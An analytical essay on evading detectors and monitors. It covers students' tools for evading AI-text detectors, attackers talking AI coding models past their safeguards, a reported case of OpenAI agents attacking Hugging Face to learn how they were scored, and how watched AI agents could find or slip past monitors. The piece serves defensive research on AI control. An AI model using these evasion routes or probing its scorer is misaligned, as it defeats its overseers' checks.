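Companies use TikTok and YouTube to advertise tools that help students avoid AI detection, according to the Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026). Some tools reword AI-written text, and others make a document look as if someone had typed it gradually. Premium tools cost $10 to $20 a month. Some companies sell both detection and evasion, and some apps let students scan their work before they submit it. Honest students also pay for these tools because they fear being falsely accused.

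Roe, Perkins and colleagues, in *Dramaturgies Of Deception*, describe a cycle in which universities demand proof of independent work, commercial services help students simulate it, universities add detectors, and further services help students evade them. This market fits the fixed-cost argument well, because a company that works out once how to get past a widely used detector can sell the result to every student who faces it, including those who know nothing about the detector. Each student has only a small reason to pay, but 10,000 students paying $15 a month would bring the company $150,000 a month.

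Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested one such commercial rewording service. They collected 642 abstracts of published research and had a Gemini model produce three versions of each: a light revision, a revision that also drew on the full article, and a new abstract written from the article alone. They then ran everything through the service and compared the verdicts of two detectors from different vendors, Pangram and GPTZero. The table gives the share of texts flagged for abstracts from 2023 to 2025.

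| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Light AI revision | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| All three AI versions | 86.5% | 61.6% |
| All three AI versions, after the rewording service | 3.4% | 3.9% |

Neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015, before language models were in common use. The flags on recent originals could therefore be correct, since some of the researchers may have used AI.

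The two detectors gave similar verdicts before the rewording but agreed only weakly afterwards. Weak agreement usually makes a second monitor more useful, but it could not help much here because both detectors missed nearly all the reworded texts. A university that acted on a flag from either detector would have caught at most 7.3 percent of them.

Karr and colleagues tested only one rewording service and no student essays. They also did not check whether the reworded abstracts kept their scientific meaning, and an abstract that lost its meaning would not count as successful evasion. The experiment does not show how the service's developers found rewording that evades detectors. They may have probed detectors thousands of times, or they may have built a tool that writes less like a typical language model.

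Turnitin (2025) responded to such services by adding a feature meant to detect text they have altered. Karr and colleagues did not test Turnitin's detector, so their results do not show how well the feature works. The services could also test their altered text against it.

### False accusations and falling use

Some universities have stopped using AI-text detectors, mainly because of the harm to honest students. Washington State University's *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection* (2026) told instructors that the university had ended its contract for the detector in February, and named six other American research universities that bar its use in misconduct cases. Nine South African universities described their policies for *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026). Some had dropped detectors and one had never adopted them. Universities can also leave a widely shared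 tool for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In November, Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reported that University College London had joined other British universities in reviewing their relationship with Turnitin.

Washington State's detector checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). Assuming a false positive rate of 1 percent, the university estimated that the detector wrongly flagged almost 1,500 of them. That estimate assumes people wrote every assignment; if AI had written a fifth of them, the same rate would give about 1,200 wrong flags. From 2023 to 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector had supplied the only evidence.

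Bergin (2025) reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that internal documents at Australian Catholic University listed nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them related to AI. The university called those figures substantially overstated and said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, including every case that rested on the detector alone. One nursing student waited six months for her case to be dismissed. Her transcript read "results withheld" during that time, and she believes she lost a graduate job because of it. The university dropped the detector in March 2025.

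False alarms also affect some writers more than others. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 2.1 percent of recent original abstracts in chemistry and 26.6 percent in theology. A student whose subject or style is often flagged has good reason to scan drafts before submitting them, and those checks may look just like a cheat's probes to the company that runs the scanner.

### What attackers' logs show

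Criminals who want an AI model's help also have to get past its safeguards. In August 2026, Talos researchers at the network company Cisco published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs and other files that attackers' AI coding tools had left behind. The attackers had exposed this material online by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

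Attackers used ordinary persuasion far more often than technical search. Most of the time, they claimed to have permission, and the model complied without checking. The researchers found no sophisticated technical attempts to deceive the models. When a model refused one attacker, the attacker switched to a model without safeguards, which did the task. In another case, the model began to object to an attacker's plans only after it had built the basic tool.

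These logs show that simple persuasion works in real criminal projects and across several companies' models. They cannot show how common each approach is among all attackers, because they come only from people careless enough to expose their files. An attacker who runs a systematic search may also be better at hiding it, or may run it on a private model. Logs from an attacker's computer also record the model's answers but usually not what the provider noticed. If a separate monitor silently flagged a session and the provider closed the account a week later, the log might show neither event.

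Still, the logs match the record from phishing, where attackers mostly used simple tricks. As long as a plain request works, an attacker has little reason to send thousands of queries to find a boundary. Stronger safeguards could change that, so the lack of technical search in 2026 is weak evidence about what attackers would do against a monitor if persuasion didn't work.

### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

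In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They could already produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them as well. METR understands that OpenAI never built that check.

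A scorer, like a monitor, applies a rule that the agent cannot see. The agents tried to find out what the scorer checked, but they hoped to read this from its code or data rather than infer it from its verdicts on probes. The attack shows that agents can put great effort into discovering how a hidden rule works when they think success depends on it. It is not evidence that they found, or tried to find, a monitor's decision boundary.

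### Whether the lessons of spam and fraud carry over

Most of the lessons carry over to people who misuse a hosted AI model, but a monitored AI agent is in a different position. These people can try again, usually see at once whether the model has refused, and can open another account or go to another provider.

| Premise | Spammer or card thief | Watched AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can try many times | Yes, while accounts or cards last | Perhaps once or twice per task, but thousands of copies may each get a try |
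| Sees the result | Usually, though sometimes late | May see only that an action failed, or nothing if staff review flags later |
| Keeps what it learns | Remembers it, shares it or sells it | Loses it when the run ends, unless it has lasting memory, a channel to other copies or further training |
| Can replace what a flag costs | Buys another account or card | Cannot replace itself if the developer withdraws the model |
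| Has something to practise on | Has to obtain or build a similar model | May share a base model with its monitor, but may be unable to run a copy of it |
| Wants to get past the monitor | Yes, for money | May have no such aim, and may do harm while pursuing a task it was given |

A single agent does not get many tries at a monitor, but a group of agents may. In the earlier worked example, a search by repeated halving took 24 queries. Twenty-four copies of an agent could make one query each, but most of the queries depend on earlier answers, so the copies would need to see one another's results and act roughly in order. Without a way to communicate, they would all make the same first guess.

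Training can make up for a model's lack of memory between attempts. If a developer rewards a model for finishing tasks and lets a monitor's verdicts affect the reward, training will favour behaviour that finishes the task and passes the monitor, even if no single copy of the model works out where the boundary is. Spam filtering has no close equivalent, because the filter's operator does not train the spammers.

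The penalty for being flagged can be much heavier for an AI agent than for a card thief. When a bank cancels a stolen card, the thief still has the other cards on the list, but a developer can stop every copy of a model at once. A reader noted in the LessWrong discussion of METR's findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, that OpenAI said after the July attack that it had deactivated the model mainly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it. This penalty deters only agents that take it into account, and someone has to act on the flag for it to protect customers.

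A shared base model changes the problem most. Another reader in the same discussion wrote that OpenAI appears to use its strongest models to watch other copies of themselves. This is an outsider's impression, but any developer whose best model is also its best available monitor has a reason to do the same. Models with a common teacher or common training data can make the same mistakes, so an agent may get a harmful action past its monitor without searching for blind spots. The agent might take the action because it sees nothing wrong with it, and the monitor might pass it for the same reason. Sharing weights with the monitor still doesn't tell the agent where the boundary lies, since the monitor has different instructions and the agent may never get to query it.

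Running many copies of an agent can make this worse or better. If 1,000 copies take the same harmful action and the monitor's verdict depends only on the action, it flags all of them or none, just as an input that passes at one bank passes at every bank with the same monitor. If the monitor seldom misses such actions, the operator usually gets a clear warning but sometimes gets none.

### What each defence would need

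Randomising monitors works only if the operator acts on the first flag. Suppose the operator picks a monitor at random for each copy of an agent, and each harmful action has a 20 percent chance of passing. If the copies act one after another and the operator stops them all at the first flag, an average of 0.25 harmful actions get through. If 1,000 copies all act within a minute and staff take an hour to respond, about 200 get through. The randomness would help a human attacker who can retry without penalty, but not an agent that gets only one try.

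The monitors in the draw also have to differ in what they miss, because varying the threshold of one monitor may achieve very little. After the rewording service altered the recent abstracts, their average Pangram scores were only 0.03 to 0.04, so moving the threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 would not have changed the result for a typical text.

Diverse monitors need separate training data, base models and teachers, and they need to be tested on the kinds of harm that matter. Buying from two vendors did not protect against the rewording service. An AI company that watches its agents with its own models would need an outside model, which may be weaker at understanding what the agents are doing. The company would also have to either share confidential code and conversations with that model or run it on its own machines. One of the company's own older models would avoid the confidentiality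 problem but could share some of the same blind spots.

Query records need to track the model across accounts and customers. A business that uses ten agents sees only those ten, while the developer may be able to compare thousands of copies doing similar work. The records have to include actions the monitor allowed, and someone or something has to read them. One reader in the LessWrong discussion worried that staff handling alerts from hundreds of agents will depend on layers of AI-written summaries, and said that Anthropic's August risk report describes this approach. Each layer could drop the detail that links one run to another. Much of the testing of text detectors and open-weight classifiers happens where the institution using the monitor keeps no record.

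Withholding feedback from an agent means responding in ways it can't see, which is difficult when the monitor must prevent harm. An operator can silently flag a suspicious file edit and reverse it later, but has to block a payment or a deletion before it happens, and the agent will see that the action failed. The operator could make the block look like an ordinary error, but honest agents would then waste time retrying, and their engineers would look for faults that don't exist. Hiding verdicts from the agent also achieves little if those verdicts shape its later training.

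Secrecy has limits with people too, because a university that accuses a student has to show its evidence, and students can learn something about what the detector flags from every report it discloses. The July attack suggests that secrecy creates a different problem with agents, because the agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked. An operator who hides how a monitor works therefore also has to protect the places where an agent could look it up, including the monitor's code, instructions and logs.
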